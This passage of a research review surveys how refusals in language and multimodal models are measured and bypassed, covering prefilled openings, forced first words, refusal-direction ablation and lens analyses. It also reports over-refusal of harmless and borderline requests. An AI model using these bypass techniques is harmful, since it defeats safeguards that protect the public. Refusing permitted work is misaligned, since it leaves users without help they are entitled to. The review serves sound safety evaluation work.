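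Larger differences are more consistent across counting rules. Under all eight rules, removing refusals from inside the models was far more effective than adding text to the prompt. The three judges in UniSAFE produced similar rankings even when their rates were far apart. For Qwen2.5-VL's replies on the image-to-text task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an attack success rate of 38.1 per cent and GPT-5 Nano gave 63.1 per cent. A difference of that size between two papers could come entirely from the choice of judge.

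A single label also hides replies that both refuse and try to answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models on 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. A judge gave each reply a main label and separately flagged any that combined refusal language with an attempted answer. The original models gave such mixed replies 0.8 to 9.1 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. After further training to refuse these questions, the figure reached 33.2 per cent for one version of InternVL3-2B, whose overall refusal rate was above 80 per cent. The questions were harmless and had no forced opening, so these figures do not show how common mixed replies are in jailbreak tests.

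### One attempt or many

A model that picks its tokens at random can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Some studies score one reply per request, while others make many attempts and count the request as a success if any of them works. If $p_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds, and attempts are independent, the expected rates over $n$ requests are

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

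where $R_1$ is the single-attempt rate and $R_k$ is the rate when any of $k$ attempts counts. If every request has a 5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts raise the rate from 5 to about 40 per cent. But if 5 per cent of requests always succeed and the rest never do, it stays at 5 per cent. A single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to work out what would happen over many attempts.

The model's settings can affect this too. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 100 harmful requests to a model at different temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses tokens. The average single-attempt rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success came to vary much more across requests. Two tests with the same single-attempt rate could therefore give quite different results after many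 attempts.

Trying several openings for each request and counting the best result has a similar effect, although the attempts are no longer identical. Scoring errors also build up with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe replies, independently each time, about 40 per cent of requests would have at least one false success after 50 attempts.

A many-attempt rate is useful when the concern is a user who keeps trying, but it measures something different from a single-attempt rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the mistake of comparing the two to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

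### What to check before comparing two rates

Before comparing two published rates for forced openings, a reader should check at least the following:

1. What each study counts as a failure, especially when the required opening leads to a refusal or to nothing useful.
2. Which part of the reply the software or judge examined, and whether that included any prefilled words.
3. Which judge the researchers used, with what instructions and cutoff, and whether they checked a sample of its decisions by hand.
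4. How many replies and how many different openings each request received, and whether one success was enough.
5. Whether the requests and model settings match, and whether each study scored the same requests without the opening under the same rule.

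## What happens inside the model when the first word is fixed

Scoring rules work on finished replies, so they cannot show whether an instruction about the first word hides a refusal or keeps one from forming. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the answer in the values the network computes before it writes anything. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* examines these values in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, comparing open questions with multiple-choice versions that the model had to answer with a single letter. Like a required phrase, this instruction leaves no room for "I'm sorry" as an opening, although the model can still choose among four letters.

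### Three ways of looking inside a model

Every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final prompt token's activation into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Those scores give the probabilities for the first word of the reply.

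The tuned lens makes this conversion early, to show which word the model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, developed it because an older method, the logit lens, fed intermediate activations straight into the final matrix and on some models produced nothing sensible. Layers do not all encode information in the same way. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a small correction for each layer $\ell$, consisting of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, and left the model itself unchanged:

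$$p^{(\ell)}(y \mid x) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\right)_y$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, LN is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the final matrix, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training brings the corrected prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's output and not the right answer, training does not reward the correction for picking up information that the model does not use.

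The refusal direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed every activation's component along $r$, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added $r$ while a model processed harmless requests, it refused those too. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Researchers measure how strongly the direction is present in an activation $h$ with the cosine similarity $\frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h \rVert \lVert r \rVert}$, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0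 when they are at right angles.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions for 11 kinds of refusal differ. A direction from a late layer may also do little more than make a particular word more likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a direction in Qwen3-1.7B, linked to admissions of not knowing, whose ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers for this reason. They also leave open whether their direction represents refusing or something like danger. The distinction matters because a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal, according to a summary of later work in *Minionese* (2026).

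Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zeros or an average and run the model again. If a word's probability then changes, the head was affecting it, whereas a lens reading or a similarity shows only a correlation.

### Reading a refusal from its first word

To study refusals before there is a reply to score, researchers use the probability of the refusal opener. Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the few tokens that usually begin a given model's refusals, call the total $P_{\text{refusal}}$, and take its log-odds:

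$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A total probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and a total of 0.05 gives about −2.9. The calculation needs one pass through the network instead of a full generated reply. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) uses the same total to flag toxic prompts, and *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies the log-odds to vision-language models.

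This works when a model's refusals nearly all start alike and its other replies do not. In an example from *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit, Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first word of its reply to harmful requests. The most likely first word for harmless requests was "Here", which averaged only 0.26. In the letter study, Llama began 99.5 per cent of its refusals of open questions with "I", compared with 1.7 per cent of its other replies. Qwen began 94.4 per cent of its refusals with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8 per cent of its other replies.

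An opening "I" or "As" is a less reliable sign of refusal in Qwen than in Llama, even though those figures are similar for both models. About 60 per cent of Qwen's replies that began with either word were refusals, compared with about 87 per cent of Llama's. Qwen refused only 375 times in 29,344 replies, and the 0.8 per cent of its other replies that began the same way came to about 230.

First-word probabilities can also differ from what a model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat's written answer differed from the option with the highest first-token probability on 51.4 per cent of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

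If an instruction dictates the first word, a low probability for "I" is evidence about $a$, the chance that the model produces the required opening, but not about $c$, the chance that the model answers afterwards. To estimate $c$, researchers would have to measure the probability of "I" at the first word after the required opening.

### The same questions with and without options

The letter study used WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. For the open version, the researchers removed the options and reworded 830 questions to make sense without them. They sampled ten replies to each open question from Llama and eight from Qwen. Llama refused about 10 per cent of the time and Qwen about 1 per cent.

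Refusals almost vanished when the prompt included the options and the instruction to answer with a letter. The most likely first word was nearly always A, B, C or D, even for questions that Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open runs. The models were about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse as on questions they never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals in the open runs.

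The researchers then used the tuned lens to follow the correct letter and the refusal opener through the layers.

| Measurement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter gains probability (multiple choice) | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal opener gains probability (open question) | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |
| Refusal direction peaks | Layer 11 | Layer 16 |

On open questions, the refusal opener built up gradually, and it rose further for questions the model often refused. On multiple-choice questions, the correct letter rose within a few layers, while the refusal opener stayed near zero throughout. The letter's rise looked the same whether or not the model tended to refuse the open version of the question.

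The flat line for the refusal opener is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers trained one lens on open prompts and another on multiple-choice prompts. The multiple-choice lens learned to reproduce final predictions in which refusal words almost never appear, so it might show no refusal at earlier layers even if some signal were there. Lens readings also do not show where a model makes a decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B with the logit lens and found that "sorry" became the top-ranked word by layer 23 of 28 in all of them, but cautions that this does not identify where the model decided to refuse.

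Similarity to the refusal direction can be measured without the lens. At layer 11 of Llama, this similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. For multiple-choice versions of the same questions, it was about 0.035 to 0.038, roughly a third as high and close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. It was about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts. Removing the direction hardly changed the letter probabilities, so the direction did not determine the model's answer.

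In Qwen, the open questions again scored higher, but all the values were near zero and there were only 67 refused questions, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. Even in Llama, a lower similarity could reflect growth in the rest of the activation rather than a weaker refusal signal, since four options give the model more to encode.

### What the letter instruction does by itself

The multiple-choice prompt differed from the open one in that it listed options, described the assistant's role differently and demanded a single letter. To separate the effects of these changes, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. They kept the options in every version. In some versions they added a sentence describing the task, and in others they added both that sentence and the letter instruction. They placed these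 additions in either the system message or the user's turn.

Without the instruction to give a letter, the refusal opener had a probability of about 0.5. With it, that probability fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. The effect held for three wordings, and there was no statistically significant difference between placing the instruction in the system message and placing it in the user's turn. With the task description alone, the refusal opener's probability was 0.34 to 0.52. In a test on 40 questions, Qwen also settled on a letter only when instructed to give one.

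This supports the first step of the competing-objectives account, in which a harmless-looking instruction displaces the opening words of a refusal. It also means that a user who can only type into a homework helper could produce the same effect as the company that writes its system message.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *When Choices Become Risks*, which tested the parts of a multiple-choice prompt separately. They wrote 300 questions in which all four options were harmful and tested 14 models without examining their internals. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 31.0 per cent of the questions when asked to choose an option and explain the choice, and on 30.0 per cent when asked only to choose. Removing the options had a larger effect, cutting the rate to 8.7 per cent.

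The two results are compatible if refusals weaken most when a prompt both offers options and requires the model to choose one. The letter study always offered options in this comparison, and Chen and colleagues always demanded an answer in theirs. The measures also differ, since Chen and colleagues had a judge model score whole replies.

### Removing the heads that write the letter

The letter study next tested whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal. It ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each one added to the scores of the four letters, then ablated the top ten on questions not used for the ranking. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal opener's rose from just under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little.

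Ablating the heads restored only a small part of the refusal, relative to the opener's value of about 0.5 when the prompt contained no letter instruction. One reason may be that the heads are in layers 24 to 31, while the similarity to the refusal direction was already low at layer 11. Later layers cannot affect earlier ones within a single pass, so the ablation could not have raised the similarity at layer 11.

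These heads raise the scores of all four letters. Because probabilities add up to one, removing the heads tends to make every other first word more likely. Removing random heads does not control for this, because random heads do not favour letters. The experiment is good evidence that letters and refusals compete to be the first word on Llama, but weaker evidence for the larger claim that a fast letter-choosing route stops a refusal from forming.

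The result did not replicate on Qwen, where the letter persisted despite ablation and refusal did not return. The study's limitations section also lists the letter-forcing system prompt as a condition in which refusal did not return, but it is unclear whether this applies to Llama. Both models are small and take only text, and all the questions come from one benchmark.

A bare letter also differs from an agreeable phrase in being the whole answer. The study therefore cannot show whether a model would return to a refusal after a required opening, and it does not test shallow safety alignment, which concerns what happens later in a reply.

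### A prefilled phrase acts elsewhere

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, prefilled the replies of four small models with agreeable openings. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short prefill cut refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent. Kwon also trained a classifier on the activation at the last prompt token, which separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. The prefill could not affect that activation, because the model computes it before reaching the reply. The prefill therefore prevented nearly all refusals without removing the information that the request was harmful.

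An instruction to begin with a certain phrase is part of the prompt, so it can change how the model represents the request, as the lower similarity on Llama suggests. The same phrase may therefore weaken refusals through different internal mechanisms depending on whether it is requested or prefilled. A prefill would not affect a monitor that reads the prompt's activations, but an instruction might.

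To find out how the prefill continues to affect the reply, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent when Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. The base model, which has no refusal training to override, responded similarly, with harmful content falling from 64 to 25 per cent. The prefill therefore seems to work mostly through ordinary text continuation, the second step of the competing-objectives account.

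Kwon's results also fit the idea that the start of a reply is the weak point, although that start is longer than one word. Adding a direction associated with harm to the prefilled words and roughly the next seven tokens brought back refusals in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent when it was added at a single opening token and 6 per cent when it was added to the later half of the reply, even at double strength. The meaning of the opening also mattered, because when the prefill introduced a poem, the model hardly ever refused but produced no harmful instructions.

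### How well the first word predicts the reply in audio models

Audio-language models are built much like vision-language models, with an encoder for speech that feeds a language model through a connecting layer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used the first token to ask which part a refusal depends on. They compared the scores $z_t$ of a set of refusal openers $\mathcal{R}$ with those of a set of compliant openers $\mathcal{C}$, such as "Sure" and "Here":

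$$G = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}$$

A positive margin $G$ means that the model leans towards refusing. Foo and Lee used a synthetic voice to read out 588 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on a related subject. On harmful speech, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an average margin of 6.85. Removing a refusal-linked direction at layer 16 of its 28-layer language model lowered the margin by 7.10, while removing the corresponding direction from the connecting layer lowered it by 0.013.

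A direction computed from text alone had 99 per cent as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech. In all five models tested, the largest effects were in the language model. These results suggest that an audio model's refusals depend heavily on the text model inside it, although Foo and Lee stress that they located what the margin depends on, not where the model computes a refusal. The effect also shrank from 7.10 to 1.79 when the harmless prompts used for comparison were worded more naturally.

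Their results also show that the model may not use a signal even if it is readable. At layer 8, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, yet removing it there lowered the margin by only 0.10. The similarity readings at layer 11 of Llama may likewise reflect a signal that the model doesn't use.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee checked whether the sign of the margin matched a judge's label for the full reply.

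| Replies | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All 180 | 81% |
| Those with a margin above 3 or below −3 | 97% |
| The 60 written after ablation | 70% |

Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62 over all 180. The first word was least informative after an intervention, when the margins were near zero, which is a problem for studies of forced openings because they use the reading to detect the intervention's effect. Part of the difference may come from the judges, since Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the unaltered replies and the HarmBench classifier labelled the ablated ones. Foo and Lee did not repeat the check on the other four models.

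A lower margin also did not always lead to a harmful answer. Ablation lowered the margin by 5.6 to 7.7 in four models. The share of refusals that became harmful answers was 75 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni, 49 per cent for Voxtral, 10 per cent for Ultravox and zero for DeSTA2.5. Ultravox started with a margin of about 13, so a drop of 7.7 would probably still leave the margin in favour of refusal.

### What would have to be repeated with images

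None of these studies combines a fixed first word with an image. The most direct extension would be to give a vision-language model the same question as typed text, as typed text beside an unrelated picture, and as writing inside a picture, each with and without the letter instruction. Comparing the two typed versions would show the effect of adding an image, while comparing typed text with writing in a picture would show whether the form of the request matters.

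Researchers would need to measure the layer windows again for image requests. *HiddenDetect* (2025) reports that signs of refusal emerge at later layers when vision-language models process jailbreak prompts that include images. If so, the layers in which Llama's refusal opener gains probability on text would be a poor guide to the relevant layers for images. The audio results make a direction computed from text a reasonable starting point, but researchers would need to test its effect on image requests separately.

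First-token readings seem feasible with images, since *The First to Know* (2024) found that a vision-language model's first-token scores contain enough information to tell whether it should follow an instruction. The readings would still need to be checked against full replies for each model, including replies that begin with the required words. A required opening such as "Tonight's soup" is in neither of Foo and Lee's word lists, so their margin would compare two sets of words that the model was unlikely to use.

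A test would also have to use real phrases instead of the letter. It could compare an agreeable sentence with a neutral one of the same length, instructing the model to begin with the sentence in one condition and prefilling it in another. In each case, it could measure the probability of the refusal opener at the start of the reply and immediately after the sentence.

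## Text-only experiments on open-weight models

Measuring activations takes a lot of work for each model, so such studies cover few models, mostly small ones. The four that Kwon examined had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. A simpler experiment, which can cover many more models, is to write the opening of a reply, let the model continue it, and score the result. Struppek and colleagues, with funding from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, did this on 50 open-weight models. They describe their study as the largest of prefilled openings to date. The smallest model had 0.6 billion parameters, and several had more than 300 billion.

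### Fifty models and 23 kinds of opening

The main test used 179 requests from ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, mostly for general information. For each request, the researchers prefilled the model's reply with 23 kinds of opening, one at a time. If the request were for a lentil soup recipe, these would include a general promise to help, a promise that mentions lentil soup, and the first line of the recipe. Other kinds included a claim that someone had given permission, a reason why answering was acceptable, and an agreeable sentence with scrambled spelling. As a baseline, the researchers also sent the requests repeatedly with no prefill. They ran the same comparison on StrongREJECT, a second set of harmful requests.

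Two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, scored the replies. The table gives rates for ClearHarm, with a reply counted as harmful only if both judges rated it harmful.

| Model | No prefill, any attempt | Best single kind of opening | Any of the 23 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
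| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening placed in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100.0% |

For most of these models, the most effective single kind of opening produced harmful replies to between 74 per cent (GLM-4.7) and more than 90 per cent of requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking was much more resistant, and so was GPT-OSS as long as it could reason first. When a request counted as a success if any of the 23 openings worked, most models came close to 100 per cent. Qwen3-Next Thinking reached 75 per cent, more than twice its rate for the best single kind, so different openings must have worked on different requests. The last column shows the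 success rate for a person who keeps trying different openings, so it is a poor guide to the effect of one fixed phrase.

A high success rate does not always mean the opening had a large effect, because the baselines vary widely. Llama 4 Maverick gave at least one harmful reply to 81 per cent of requests without any prefill, so the openings added only 16 percentage points, compared with 90 on Qwen3-Next Instruct. A model's baseline can also depend on the set of requests. DeepSeek-R1's was 83 per cent on ClearHarm and 22 per cent on StrongREJECT, yet with the openings its rate was at least 90 per cent on both.

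With only one judge, the measured effect of the openings would also have depended on which judge was used. Without a prefill, GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged a harmful reply from Qwen3-Next Instruct for 11 per cent of requests, and Qwen3Guard flagged one for 70 per cent. With the openings, both judges flagged one for at least 97 per cent, an increase of 86 points for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 30 for Qwen3Guard.

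### Which openings had the most effect

Across six of the newest models, a general promise to help led to a harmful reply 19.6 per cent of the time on average. A promise that named the topic did so 47.1 per cent of the time, and the three most effective kinds of opening averaged 67 to 74 per cent. Openings that broke up or scrambled the text worked poorly. These results fit the idea that the model is continuing ordinary text, since a sentence that states the subject leads more naturally into an answer than a vague promise does.

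A required phrase such as "Certainly, here is the list" is much closer to a general promise, which had a low rate, than to the elaborate openings that produced the highest rates. The highest rates therefore probably overstate what such a phrase would do to a recent model. The phrase may have more effect on older or smaller models. In Kwon's test of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a short agreeable prefill removed nearly all refusals, although Kwon counted refusals, not harmful replies.

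The low figure also suggests that GPT-OSS-Safeguard did not often count a prefilled promise by itself as a violation. Its instructions might have allowed this, because they treat an explicit agreement to help as a violation even if only vague information follows. But if this had happened often, general promises should have been among the most successful openings.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) provides a smaller check on openings that name the topic. It reports an average attack success rate of 49.6 per cent across five models when the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable reply were prefilled. This is close to the 47.1 per cent in the larger study, but the models and scoring differed, so the match may be a coincidence. Rates also varied among the five models, and Llama-3-8B's was between 83.5 and 87.5 per cent even after further training designed to make refusals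 harder to bypass.

### Why larger models did no better

The Llama 3 chat models show the effect of size most clearly because they range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Their StrongREJECT rates below again count a reply only when both judges labelled it harmful.

| Model | No prefill, any attempt | Any of the 23 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.5% | 92.7% |
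| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.5% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.1% | 90.7% |

The larger models refused plain requests far more reliably, but this advantage almost disappeared when they were given an opening for the reply. Shallow safety alignment would produce this pattern, because a larger model may be better at starting a refusal but no better at returning to one after a different opening. Struppek and colleagues also conclude that susceptibility seems to depend more on training data and alignment than on the number of parameters.

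A comparison with base models supports the same conclusion. With the best single opening, refusal training made no visible difference in Llama-3.1-405B. The base version gave harmful replies to 89.9 per cent of ClearHarm requests, and the chat version to 91.1 per cent.

Results for the Qwen families are less consistent. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, the rate for any opening on ClearHarm rose with size, from 70 per cent at 4 billion parameters to 84 per cent at 235 billion. Qwen3-30B was somewhat more resistant than Qwen3-32B, at 90 against 98 per cent. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, might explain such exceptions. The evidence is mixed. Qwen3-30B has that design and was more resistant than the dense Qwen3-32B, but the two larger Qwen3-2507 Thinking models also have it and were less resistant than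 the 4-billion-parameter model.

Rates near 100 per cent can hide differences between models, so the rate for the best single opening is also useful. Qwen3's rate with its best opening falls from 82 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 53 per cent at 30 billion, then returns to 82 per cent at 32 billion. Most of the dip comes from the judges disagreeing about which replies were harmful. Each judge on its own gave a rate above 81 per cent at every size.

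### What reasoning models changed

When a model reasons before it answers, a researcher can put the opening at the start of the reasoning or the start of the answer. Struppek and colleagues mainly did the former. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking then tended to write the harmful material in the reasoning and often refused in the answer. The researchers counted these replies as successes because the reasoning already contained well-organised instructions.

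That rule makes sense for someone running the model at home, who can read everything it writes, but it overstates the risk for a homework helper that shows only the final answer. A study of such a service would need to score the final answer separately.

The researchers also skipped the reasoning stage and prefilled the answer directly. This made the largest difference on GPT-OSS-120B. When the opening was placed in its reasoning, the model usually explained briefly why it could not help and then refused, so even 23 openings produced a harmful reply to only 25 per cent of requests. With the reasoning skipped, the figure was 100 per cent. Even without an opening, skipping the reasoning raised the baseline from 0.6 to 29.6 per cent.

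Reasoning did not protect every model in this way. Qwen3-32B's baseline fell from 66 to 9 per cent when the researchers skipped its reasoning. The scoring rule is one likely explanation, because a model can produce harmful text in its reasoning before it decides to refuse. The newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models mostly reasoned even when the researchers tried to skip that step.

Models that resisted general-purpose openings could still be vulnerable to openings written for them. An opening tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the rate to 54.8 per cent, from 32.4 per cent with the most effective of the 23 general-purpose kinds. Ending the model's reasoning immediately after the tailored opening raised the rate to 83.8 per cent. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored opening reached 92.2 per cent while leaving some of the reasoning in place. Results from the 23 kinds therefore underestimate what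 a determined person with the weights could achieve.

### Effects on answer quality

A harmful reply may be useless if the opening has also damaged the model's ability to answer. Struppek and colleagues tested for this in GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen3-Next models, using harmless questions from MATH-500 (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science).

GPT-OSS normally solved 96.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. When its reasoning was skipped and an opening was added, its score fell by 10 to 54 points for almost all the openings. On the science questions, it lost an average of 14.8 points. Most of the loss probably came from the missing reasoning, because the tailored opening, which kept some of the reasoning, lowered its scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. The Qwen3-Next models continued to reason where they normally would, and most openings had little or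 no effect on their mathematics scores. The exceptions were mainly openings that disrupted the text, and these seldom produced harmful replies.

These tests may exaggerate the loss on harmful requests, because many ClearHarm requests depend on recalling facts, which a model can do without much reasoning. However, the study did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct, and it did not include specialised technical requests where a loss of reasoning might matter more.

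The researchers also compared the prefilled models with versions whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of replies for clarity, completeness and depth, with each pair shown in both orders. For GPT-OSS, it preferred the prefilled model's reply 86.9 per cent of the time. It preferred the edited model's reply 85.8 per cent of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2 per cent for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The researchers call this comparison preliminary. It used the most helpful successful reply to each request and favoured longer ones, so it reflects the best output a person could collect rather than a typical reply.

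### What the prefill results leave open

All these figures measure what happens once an opening is in place. In the two-step calculation, they estimate $c$ but not $a$, the chance that the model writes the opening when asked, so they are a poor guide to what someone typing into a homework helper could achieve.

Prefill results are an even poorer guide to the effect of instructed openings in reasoning models, because an instructed opening does not skip the reasoning. The 90.5 per cent for GPT-OSS's best opening comes from a setup that a user who can only type messages could not create. The prefill results are most useful for someone deciding whether to release a model's weights.

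The study also provides little evidence about images. Two of its 50 models, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, take text and up to five images as input and reply in text, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The researchers tested these two without pictures because both sets of harmful requests consist of text. With the best single opening, Scout gave harmful replies to 90.5 per cent of ClearHarm requests and Maverick to 88.3 per cent, much like the text-only Llama models. Being able to process images did not protect them on text requests. Evidence about the effect of adding a picture has to come from other models, such as Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.

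Struppek and colleagues tested the Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which take only text, as Willison (2024) notes in *Llama 3.2*. GLM-4.7 is also a text model. The Llama 3.2 family includes vision-language models with 11 and 90 billion parameters, which Meta describes as drop-in replacements for the matching text models, but the study's results do not cover them.

### Forced answers to harmless questions

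The prefill study used only requests that a model should refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* examined the opposite problem, in which models refuse harmless classification tasks. It tested 16 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to rate how offensive or polite a text was, or to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Most prompts required the model to answer as a particular kind of person would, such as a Muslim person or a woman.

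The prompts had three levels of strictness. Some contained only the question, some required the answer to be only a label, and some added that the model must pick one of the options. None specified an exact opening, but requiring only a label leaves no room for a refusal, much like the instruction to answer with a letter in multiple-choice tests.

For the offensiveness task, the study reports refusal rates for the freest wording ($u$) and for all three wordings together ($m$). Because it balanced the wordings, each should account for about a third of the prompts, so the average refusal rate for the two stricter wordings is about $(3m-u)/2$. The last column below gives this estimate.

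| Model | Free wording | All wordings | Two stricter wordings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.9% | 76.5% | about 84% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.3% | 87.4% | about 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.6% | 23.5% | about 8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 52.0% | 17.3% | about 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.7% | 13.2% | about 0% |

Insisting on a label removed most or all of the refusals in the three newer models. Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B refused almost nothing when the prompt did not include a persona, so the stricter wording seems to have cancelled an over-refusal the persona had triggered. Such pressure can get a harmful answer out of a model, but it can also correct a refusal the model should not have given.

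Both Llama 2 models appear to have refused more often under the strict wordings. The paper lists them among the models that refuse more under the free wording, but its overall rates imply even more refusals under the strict ones. The counting method might explain part of this, because the software identified refusals by the first words of a reply and would have missed a free-form reply that discussed the text for a sentence before declining to rate it. Llama 2's refusal training may also have been strong enough to override the format instruction.

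Opposite effects on different models could also explain why the study ranks prompt wording last among its four influences on refusal, behind the model, the task and the persona. In an average over 16 models, a rise in refusals on Llama 2 would partly cancel a fall on Llama 3, and several other models hardly refused at all. Yet Qwen1.5-32B refused half the offensiveness prompts under one wording and almost none under another. The study counted refusals but did not grade the labels, so it does not show whether the extra answers were any good.

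The system message Meta suggests for Llama 4 applies a related form of pressure by ruling out several moralising phrases and telling the model not to refuse political prompts. Meta says a good system message can reduce false refusals, but in Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests, rules against refusal wording also led to more harmful answers. Meta's documentation gives no measurements of either effect, so an operator who adopts the message would need to test the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

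## Controlled experiments with image inputs

An image can contain the request itself, as when a user photographs a handwritten note asking for a recipe. It can also contain the instruction about how the reply should begin, or accompany text that already includes everything the user wants. When someone sends a harmful picture with a shortened question, both the wording of the request and the presence of an image change, so either could explain a change in refusals. To isolate the effect of the image, an experiment must hold the request fixed.

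### The same text with and without a blank image

In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of merely including an image. They sent each typed request twice, once alone and once with a plain white image. They used the same text both times and the same image file for every request, so the image contained no information about any particular request.

The researchers tested four hosted models and seven open-weight models, which they ran themselves without filters. They used 100 neutral instructions, 100 harmful requests and 100 borderline requests, which are harmless questions that sound harmful. The borderline requests came from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal. GPT-5-mini was the judge model. In the table, the first number in each cell is the rate for text alone and the second is the rate with the blank image. A dash means the researchers gave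 no result.

| Model | Neutral requests refused (%) | Borderline requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2 → 5 | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 → 2 | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
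| Qwen2-VL-7B | – | 72 → 80 | 2 → 2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1 → 3 | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | – | 4 → 13 | – |
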